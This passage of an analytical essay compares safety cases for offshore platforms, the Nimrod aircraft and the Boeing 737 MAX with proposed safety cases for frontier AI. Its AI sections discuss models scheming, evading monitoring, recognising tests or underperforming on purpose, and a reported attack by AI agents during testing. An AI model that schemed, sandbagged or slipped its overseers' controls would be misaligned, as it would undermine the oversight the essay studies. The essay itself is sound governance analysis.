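As at Texas City, leaks are a better guide, and HSE has kept a detailed database of them since 1992. Operators reported more than 100 major or significant releases of oil and gas a year around 2000, and 61 in 2008–09. The next year the figure rose to 85, about the largest rise that chance would usually produce. Much of the longer decline came well after every platform had an accepted safety case, during a separate campaign by HSE and the industry to reduce leaks. British oil output also halved over the decade, although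 the number of platforms changed much less.

The United States offers a comparison because its offshore rules were mostly prescriptive until 2010. The presidential commission on *Deepwater Horizon* found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, which makes it harder to blame the difference on careless firms. But Europe includes Norway, which had its own system, and the two regions differ in platforms, contractors and weather. Most offshore deaths also come from everyday accidents such as falls, and Texas City showed that these reveal little about the risk of an explosion.

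Other changes came at the same time. Rules from 1989 required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, which addressed the failure that destroyed Piper Alpha more directly than a written safety case could. Companies also rebuilt shelters and improved their permit systems because they feared another disaster. Some of this spending would have happened without safety cases, although they probably helped engineers decide where to spend the money.

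Official evaluations do little to settle whether the regulations worked. HSE evaluated the 1992 regulations in 1995, when they were still new. HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) recommended keeping the 2005 regulations, but by then they applied only to inland waters such as estuaries. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found that many operators were neglecting the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, though it had accepted a safety case for every installation.

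The regime probably made British platforms safer, but nobody has measured by how much. The best evidence is about individual parts of it. Moving the inspectors out of the ministry removed a known conflict of interest, and operators had to study their hazards to get a safety case accepted before they could produce oil. The inspections show that an operator can have a good safety case and still fail to maintain the valves it describes, and the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, showed that the safety case itself can be worthless.

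### Safety cases for AI

In 2024 several research groups proposed that AI developers write safety cases too. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, supported by tests in which experts try hard to draw out dangerous abilities. For a more capable model, the developer can argue that controls such as isolation and monitoring would stop it from causing one. The developer can also argue that the model is trustworthy and would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. Finally, the developer can rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned credibility as advisers.

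These arguments get harder to support as models improve. Inability was a reasonable argument for most models in 2024, but it has not worked for hacking since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer can test control by paying skilled people to try to defeat its safeguards, but trustworthiness is much harder to test if a model can recognise the test.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divided a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and considered how companies could use one to govern themselves and how regulators could require one. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, started a programme of safety case "sketches" with two frontier developers and several research groups. Its *Safety cases at AISI* acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for much more advanced models. The sketches were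 meant to show which experiments were missing. This is a sensible use of the method, but it is very different from the offshore regime, where a gap in the evidence is a reason not to operate.

Companies were writing similar ideas into their safety frameworks. Twelve developers had published such frameworks by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In 2024 Anthropic planned to require an "affirmative case" for models at a future danger level, and Google DeepMind listed a safety case, tested by a red team, among its safeguards for deployment. Google DeepMind has since written such cases, and outsiders have reviewed its work.

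OpenAI moved in this direction after the July attack. In September 2026 it described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out layered safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the company may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

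The main safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) is dependable enough to prevent harm by itself. Once employees use the model for work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the argument for safety shifts from control towards trustworthiness just as the model gets more access and more users. The safety reviews should therefore require the most evidence at those transitions, where evidence is hardest to obtain.

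An ALARP calculation for AI would also be nearly useless at present. Suppose an AI system could cause an accident that killed a million people. With HSE's value for a life and a factor of 10, removing a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of that accident would justify spending about £13 million a year. Removing a 1 in 1,000 chance would justify £13 billion, though HSE would consider such a risk intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it. The AI Security Institute notes that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are, and no accident record can settle the dispute. A developer also loses more from delay than an oil company does, since oil stays in the ground but customers may go to a rival.

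Even the first step of a safety case, describing the system, is difficult for AI. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for, then argue that the system is safe in a specified environment. An oil platform stays inside its boundary, but an AI agent that can write programs, use new tools or contact other agents may not, so its safety case has to include evidence that the boundary will hold.

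### What AI still lacks

AI companies have taken up the idea of a safety case more readily than the law around it.

| Element | British offshore platforms | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety case | Compulsory | Voluntary, at some companies |
| Limits on acceptable risk | HSE publishes them | Each company sets its own |
| Independent verification | Compulsory for safety-critical equipment | Pilot schemes |
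| Role for the workforce | Operators must consult elected representatives | Some rights to report or publicise problems |
| Revision | Before major changes, with a review at least every five years | OpenAI reviews a model before each new stage |
| Regulator that can refuse permission | HSE | None in Britain, the EU or the United States |

The gap in verification has begun to narrow. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The scheme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Working for the company they check does not disqualify the assessors, since offshore verifiers do the same. But OpenAI's scheme is a voluntary pilot that the company could end if the findings became inconvenient,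 which an oil company cannot do with its verification.

The lack of a power to refuse is more serious. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their own safety advisers, so for most decisions they act as both the operator and the regulator. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice send the European Commission a report on a model's risks before releasing it, which is close to submitting a safety case, but they don't have to wait for the Commission to accept it. The Commission can still make a company withdraw a dangerous model afterwards. China requires public chatbots to register before launch, although its checks focus largely on prohibited content.

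The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the same gap in Britain. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten weaknesses in the country's approach to AI safety, including the lack of agreed risk thresholds, independent checks on companies' claims, safety evidence before release, and any power to halt deployment. The committee praises the AI Security Institute's expertise but points out that it "is not a regulator" and depends on companies for access to new models.

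After Piper Alpha, Britain moved inspectors who already knew the platforms into HSE, which could stop production. Britain could give the AI Security Institute's specialists similar authority, but it would have less effect, because the platforms stand in British waters, whereas most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Britain could keep their models off its own market, but that would not prevent harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. To have HSE's power over that hazard, a regulator would need authority in the country where the developer trains and tests its models, and would have to use it before training begins.

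## Nimrod: a safety case that concealed the danger

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. The fire started low in the fuselage, where the crew could not reach it and there was no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first warning, another pilot saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died. Staff at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had rated this kind of fire "tolerable" in the Nimrod safety case, which was completed the year before.

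The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the loss. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and met a hot-air duct. The manufacturers created this risk in stages. They fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a second hot-air system in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

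There had been warnings. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) described fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had alarmed nobody, and called this lack of alarm normalisation of deviance. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

### How the hazard got past three organisations

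From September 2002, MOD rules required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case took about four years and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems, the manufacturers' successor, did the first two phases, and the MOD team that managed the Nimrod did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

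BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air ducts, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and the review found that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the key meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The MOD team had put a fairly junior person in charge and signed off the reports without reading them carefully. It then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 as tolerable. BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

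The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had no part in the safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, even knew it existed. An offshore operator would have had to consult its workers' representatives about its safety case.

All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. NASA's managers had taken similar reassurance from 24 shuttle flights. The Nimrod's record was much longer, but part of it no longer applied. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about half as old as the fleet, and the RAF had flown the Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s.

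The MOD was also cutting costs. Its logistics organisation, which supported the fleet, aimed to reduce them by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the review that officers who wanted promotion once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget.

### Ten names

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: five from the MOD (including two four-star officers), three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ, according to The Independent. His terms of reference included assessing where responsibility lay, whereas the panel that examined BP's refineries had no mandate to assign blame. He wrote that he had named people only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest" (SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*). The two four-star officers had run the logistics organisation during the cuts. The other eight had worked on the safety case or managed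 people who did. Aviation Week's *More Nimrod Repercussions* reported that QinetiQ suspended its two employees and appointed a former judge to investigate.

The review had no statutory powers and worked from MOD premises with some MOD staff, but the microbiologist Hugh Pennington thought, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, that its conclusions left no doubt about its independence. An unsigned campaign website, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, objects that the people named had no right of reply. It also argues that the failings began in the 1980s, long before the period for which Haddon-Cave blamed those people.

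The second objection has some force. The review dated the design flaws to between 1969 and 1989, but the ten people it named had all worked on the Nimrod, or run its logistics, much later. Similarly, after Chernobyl, plant staff went to prison but no designer stood trial. Naming people is easiest to defend for the handover meetings, where the review found that managers had knowingly misled their customer, and harder for those who ran an underfunded organisation badly, since a successor with the same budget might have done no better.

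Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the MOD had a "cavalier approach to safety". He thought the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure, not indifference. He also wanted what safety specialists call a just culture, which holds people accountable for their conduct without making them afraid to report mistakes.

### From safety cases to "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations by his own count, and the government accepted almost all of them. The most important was to create an independent regulator for military aviation. The defence secretary confirmed the plan to Parliament in December 2009, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, opened in April 2010.

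He wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would set out to manage risks instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one short document, backed by a single risk register, throughout its life. The armed forces and the regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

Under this plan, the regulator would own the risk case and help to write it, so it would be judging its own work, which is hard to reconcile with his demand for independence. Offshore, the operator writes the case and HSE decides whether to accept it.

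The new name did not last. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the MOD reviewed and rejected risk cases. A later military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety case", and its chapter on common pitfalls draws on the Nimrod.

The new regulator has lasted. *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026), from the MOD's equipment organisation, DE&S, credits the review with a stronger and more accountable safety culture, though this is the ministry's view of itself. Some evidence beyond that self-assessment comes from 2016, when the RAF effectively grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found faulty wiring. Aerossurance saw the state of those aircraft as a reason to question how much had improved, but the RAF did ground them before anyone died, which the MOD had failed to do with the Nimrod.

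### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many other military safety cases. He used the term "paper safety" for the comfort an organisation takes from having a document, whether or not the equipment is any safer. Consultants wrote long reports, partly to justify their invoices, sometimes without ever having seen the aircraft. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked that the consultants had followed the right process but seldom asked whether the argument was sound.

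These problems were not limited to the armed forces, and people in the field had known about them for years. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha inquiry had brought safety cases to the North Sea, also investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. A senior rail inspector told him then that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective".

In 2011, Nancy Leveson made a more fundamental criticism, which would apply even to conscientious authors. She argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. An author who has to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so. The usual diagrams make this worse because they start with the claim of safety at the top and put supporting claims and evidence beneath it. Haddon-Cave had seen such diagrams several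 yards long, and warned that their complexity gives false comfort.

There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) found almost no serious research on whether they are worth their cost. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. The three researchers work at the University of York, where colleagues developed much of the modern safety case method, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

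Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail. Most safety measures lack this kind of evidence, because major accidents are rare and nobody can run a controlled trial on nuclear plants. They would rather ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere, for instance in meeting detailed technical standards. A safety case that achieves nothing still takes money and engineers away from other safety work.

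### Doubts that block acceptance

Haddon-Cave nevertheless defends safety cases as "invaluable". He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. The record partly supports him, because BAE Systems' staff did list the hazard, and anyone who had read their reports properly could have seen that nobody had dealt with it.

But if every bad safety case counts as its authors' failure, no accident could be evidence against the method. INSAG's diagnosis of poor safety culture at Chernobyl had the same weakness. A method also has to work for the people who use it, who are often hurried and want to conclude that the system is safe.

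A better defence is to change how safety cases are written. Two York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, proposed that authors argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and say where more work is needed. Assurance 2.0, a newer method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, goes further by having authors and reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a step in the argument, and attach them to that step. The authors must answer each defeater or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A reviewer can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough.

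If BAE Systems had claimed that leaking fuel could not reach anything hot enough to ignite it, reviewers could have recorded three doubts against the claim: the history of fuel leaks, the possibility of an overflow during refuelling and, from November 2004, the burst duct. The MOD could not have accepted the claim until someone had answered all three.

The rule for accepting a safety case matters more than the record of doubts about it. BAE Systems had recorded many doubts by marking hazards as open, but the MOD still signed off the work. Assurance 2.0 would have helped only if unanswered doubts had blocked sign-off and someone with no stake in finishing the work had read the reports.

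### Do AI safety cases come too late?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises an objection similar to Leveson's against safety cases for AI. He thinks writing one would have bad "epistemic effects" on researchers, because they would be arguing that their model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about its risks, including evidence that it is dangerous.

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt has found a fault in the AI version of the safety case, not in the original. They argue that in aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired, recording what risk remains and who accepted it. An aircraft engine is fit to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. AI researchers, by contrast, have mostly proposed safety arguments for a model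 that already exists. The developer tests the finished model, fails to find anything dangerous, and concludes that the model can be released.

Their alternative starts from the claim that a model will not lead to a catastrophe. They break this claim down by hazard and give two examples: a model that hides its real aims from its developers, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, the developer must describe its precautions during development, at release and afterwards. If the training data contain dangerous knowledge about weapons, for example, the developer records what it did to stop the model from sharing that knowledge, how well that worked, and who accepted the remaining risk.

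Feakins and colleagues are right that a decision about release comes too late for some hazards. A safety case for release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. OpenAI later called for safety documentation during training, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues recommend.

The comparison with an engine is less convincing. Engineers can often calculate how a thicker blade will behave before they make one. AI developers usually can't predict how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour, so they have to train the model to find out. A safety case that covered development would still depend heavily on tests of the result. The proposal also assumes that the older industries' methods work, but the 2021 paper, which Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote, found little evidence that they do.

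Starting earlier would not fully answer Greenblatt either. A developer that gathers evidence for two years to show that its model is safe can be as biased as one that does so in two weeks, and will have invested more in the conclusion. Someone else needs the job of arguing the opposite. Clymer and colleagues suggested this in 2024, proposing that reviewers examine a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the MOD had rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Their historical point is fair, but it doesn't show that a second document arguing the other side would be a bad idea.

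### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested the safety case with Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total.

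The argument has two premises. The first is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had a basic awareness of its own situation and matched the most skilled humans at stealth, meaning the ability to act without its overseers noticing. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

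| Part of the argument | Google DeepMind's support | Reviewers' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires both abilities | Expert opinion and a comparison with human employees | Past accidents contradict it, and the sources support a weaker claim |
| The model lacks at least one | Tests on stand-in tasks | The results are only weak evidence about real use |
| So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming | The two steps above | "Severe harm" has no definition, and the system has no clear boundary |

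The reviewers focused on the first step. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Ordinary controls failed to stop either change, even though nobody at either company had tried to hide it.

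The CrowdStrike outage is a better example than Knight Capital's loss, which falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm ($1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident). Both were honest mistakes, whereas Google DeepMind's claim is about a model with hidden aims. Even so, the CrowdStrike outage refutes the general premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and Google DeepMind had offered little else to support its claim.

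As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that the first step is wrong. After the tests, there is still a 20% chance that the model has the necessary stealth and a 20% chance that it has the necessary awareness. If these chances are independent, the model has both abilities with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the whole argument holds with a probability of 0.7 × 0.96, or about 67%. Perfect tests would raise that only to 70%. If a single flaw undermined both sets of tests, however, the model could have both abilities with a probability of up to 20%, and the probability that the argument holds could fall to 56%. On these numbers, Google DeepMind would gain far more from better evidence for its first step than from more tests. Even if the argument failed, the model might still be harmless, because it might have no hidden aims.

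The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without the ability would do badly 95% of the time, and that having and lacking the ability seemed equally likely beforehand. If a model with the ability would do badly only 5% of the time, a bad result makes it 95% likely that the ability is missing. But if the tasks are too narrow, or the model may deliberately underperform, a capable model might do badly half the time, and the same result makes it only 66% likely. Barrett and colleagues gave no numbers, because they thought any would be too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

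Some gaps were more basic. Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that severe harm means incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and had left society to decide the exact threshold. The safety case did not specify whether it covered only the model or also any tools and memory that Google might add. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Android, Chrome and Gmail. A boundary this vague would be unacceptable in a safety case for an oil platform. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research.

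It was also unclear when the case would stop being valid. A model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so Google DeepMind had a commercial reason to improve an ability it was relying on the model to lack. Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for the near future, but Barrett and colleagues wanted the company to state in advance what behaviour would invalidate it.

Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. In its safety case, the company had already acknowledged several important doubts but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps more to the state of the field than to the company. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the safety case was only research.

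The review is better evidence for outside scrutiny than for Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield, who helped create the method, was one of the reviewers. Team members had also raised many of the main doubts when they first read the case separately, before the structured analysis, and the more experienced members raised more of them. A few experts with time to read carefully might have found most of the problems by any method.

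Four person-months is not much work for that. Nobody at QinetiQ read the Nimrod reports before signing them off, and a legal duty to hire an auditor would not by itself prevent such a failure. Delay is a bigger obstacle for AI companies than the work involved, because a three-month review could hold up a release in a competitive market. Barrett and colleagues suggest that closer contact with developers would save time, since they could have sent the case back early to ask for the missing information. They also want developers to say when they are withholding evidence and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers in confidence.

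Barrett and colleagues recommend that the organisation, not an individual, be the author of a safety case, and that staff write it in a no-blame culture. That would make it easier for engineers to record doubts. But Haddon-Cave found that responsibility for the Nimrod was so diluted that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. An AI developer could protect engineers who raise doubts and still require one named executive to accept each unanswered doubt in writing.

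## Boeing 737 MAX: when the company certifies itself

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. In both cases a sensor gave false readings, and the flight-control software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the plane in March 2017, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

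### One sensor and an assumption about pilots

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. Updating the existing 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane, as Barkett and colleagues explain, and it spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

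The plane had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. FAA rules forbid a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, and this rating made one sensor acceptable. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

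*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a near miss the day before the Lion Air crash. A mechanic had just fitted a reconditioned sensor. On the next flight it gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they crashed.

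The FAA then reminded airlines about the cut-off switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but at high speed they could not turn the stabilizer's hand wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The two Lion Air pilots had more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s, but Boeing had never told them that MCAS existed. Some early accounts blamed the airlines, and Lion Air's maintenance did have real faults. Its mechanic gave investigators photographs of the sensor repair that turned out to show a different plane.

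### What the FAA knew

MCAS was much weaker when Boeing first described it to the FAA.

| | Early design | After the 2016 change |
|---|---|---|
| When it could activate | Rare manoeuvres at high speed | Also at low speed |
| What triggered it | A steep angle and a high g-force | A steep angle alone |
| Largest movement of the stabilizer each time | 0.6° | 2.5° |

In 2013 Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification and training work. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system. Test flights in early 2016 showed that the MAX also handled badly at low speed, so Boeing expanded MCAS. On 30 March 2016, as the company was approving the change, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

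Some people at the FAA, including its test pilots, knew about the expansion, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training did not. In November 2016 Forkner discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The FAA's report on pilot training, published in July 2017, still left MCAS out.

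After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, because it expected a reminder to pilots to keep the risk low. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA has long let industry engineers check aircraft on its behalf. It used to appoint them individually, and they reported directly to it. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed its own representatives under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

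There is a good case for delegation. The people who understand a new flight-control system best are usually the ones who designed it, and the FAA could not easily hire enough of them. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. An expert committee set up by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound. The safety record was also excellent, with only one passenger killed in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and the Lion Air crash.

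The House committee's Democratic majority staff reached a harsher verdict. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists their themes, which include production pressure, a culture of concealment and conflicted representation, in which Boeing's representatives served both the company and the FAA. In December 2015, one of these representatives asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS, but the concern did not reach the FAA. In a Boeing survey the next year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

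Several FAA engineers wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but their managers accepted Boeing's argument that it was too late to change the design.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that they had followed the certification rules. The House committee accepted that the plane might have complied, and took this as proof that the rules were defective.

Delegation did the most harm where it let Boeing decide what the FAA needed to know. A regulator that doesn't redo every calculation still has to be told when a company makes a hazardous system four times as powerful.

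### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA now approves each of Boeing's representatives individually, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA had already required the MCAS software to use both sensors before the MAX could fly again, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

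The results have been mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. That was a factory mistake, so it is weak evidence of how well the FAA now checks designs. The next month, an expert group created by the 2020 law found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against representatives, but that managers could still do so through decisions on pay and furloughs.

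In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, alleging among other things that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. By this account, the check had worked, but Congress's ban had not stopped the pressure on representatives. The proposed fines were a small fraction of the price of one plane.

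Congress had required a modern cockpit alert system on any airliner certified after December 2022. Days before the deadline, it exempted two new versions of the MAX in exchange for other safety improvements.

### A prosecution without a conviction

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge alleged that two employees had deceived the FAA staff who decided on pilot training. It did not cover the decision to rely on one sensor. The department agreed the same day to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility and paid $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a fine.

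Forkner was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. Boeing had admitted to committing fraud through Forkner and one other employee, who was never charged.

The deferral was due to end two days after the Alaska Airlines blowout. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice decided that Boeing had breached its terms by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. The department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* describes what followed. Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but on 5 December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, objecting to how the department would choose the monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and Boeing agreed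 to pay or invest $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for its own compliance, safety and quality programmes.

O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge that November. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), by a lawyer for the families, quotes his complaint that the government now expected Boeing to fix its culture by hiring "a consultant of its own choosing". According to Fortune (2025), the department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment. O'Connor called this argument "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession, but he concluded that he had no authority to keep the case open.

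The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit ruled on 31 March that prosecutors had consulted them properly and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The court refused in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

Relatives got further in the civil courts. Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court, Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. In August, a jury awarded the family of a UN worker killed in the crash $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. But the same month, a Delaware judge dismissed one of the suits seeking to hold directors and officers liable for the problems behind the 2024 blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit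 Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

Over five years of criminal proceedings, Boeing confessed and paid a great deal of money, but it never went to trial. The public learned much more from the House committee, which obtained about 600,000 pages of records and published its findings about 18 months after the second crash.

### Self-assessment in AI law

Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers' safety frameworks to Boeing's self-certification. The developers have more freedom than Boeing had in one respect. Boeing's representatives checked the MAX against the FAA's standards, and the FAA issued the certificate, whereas an AI developer in the United States writes most of its own standards and needs no certificate.

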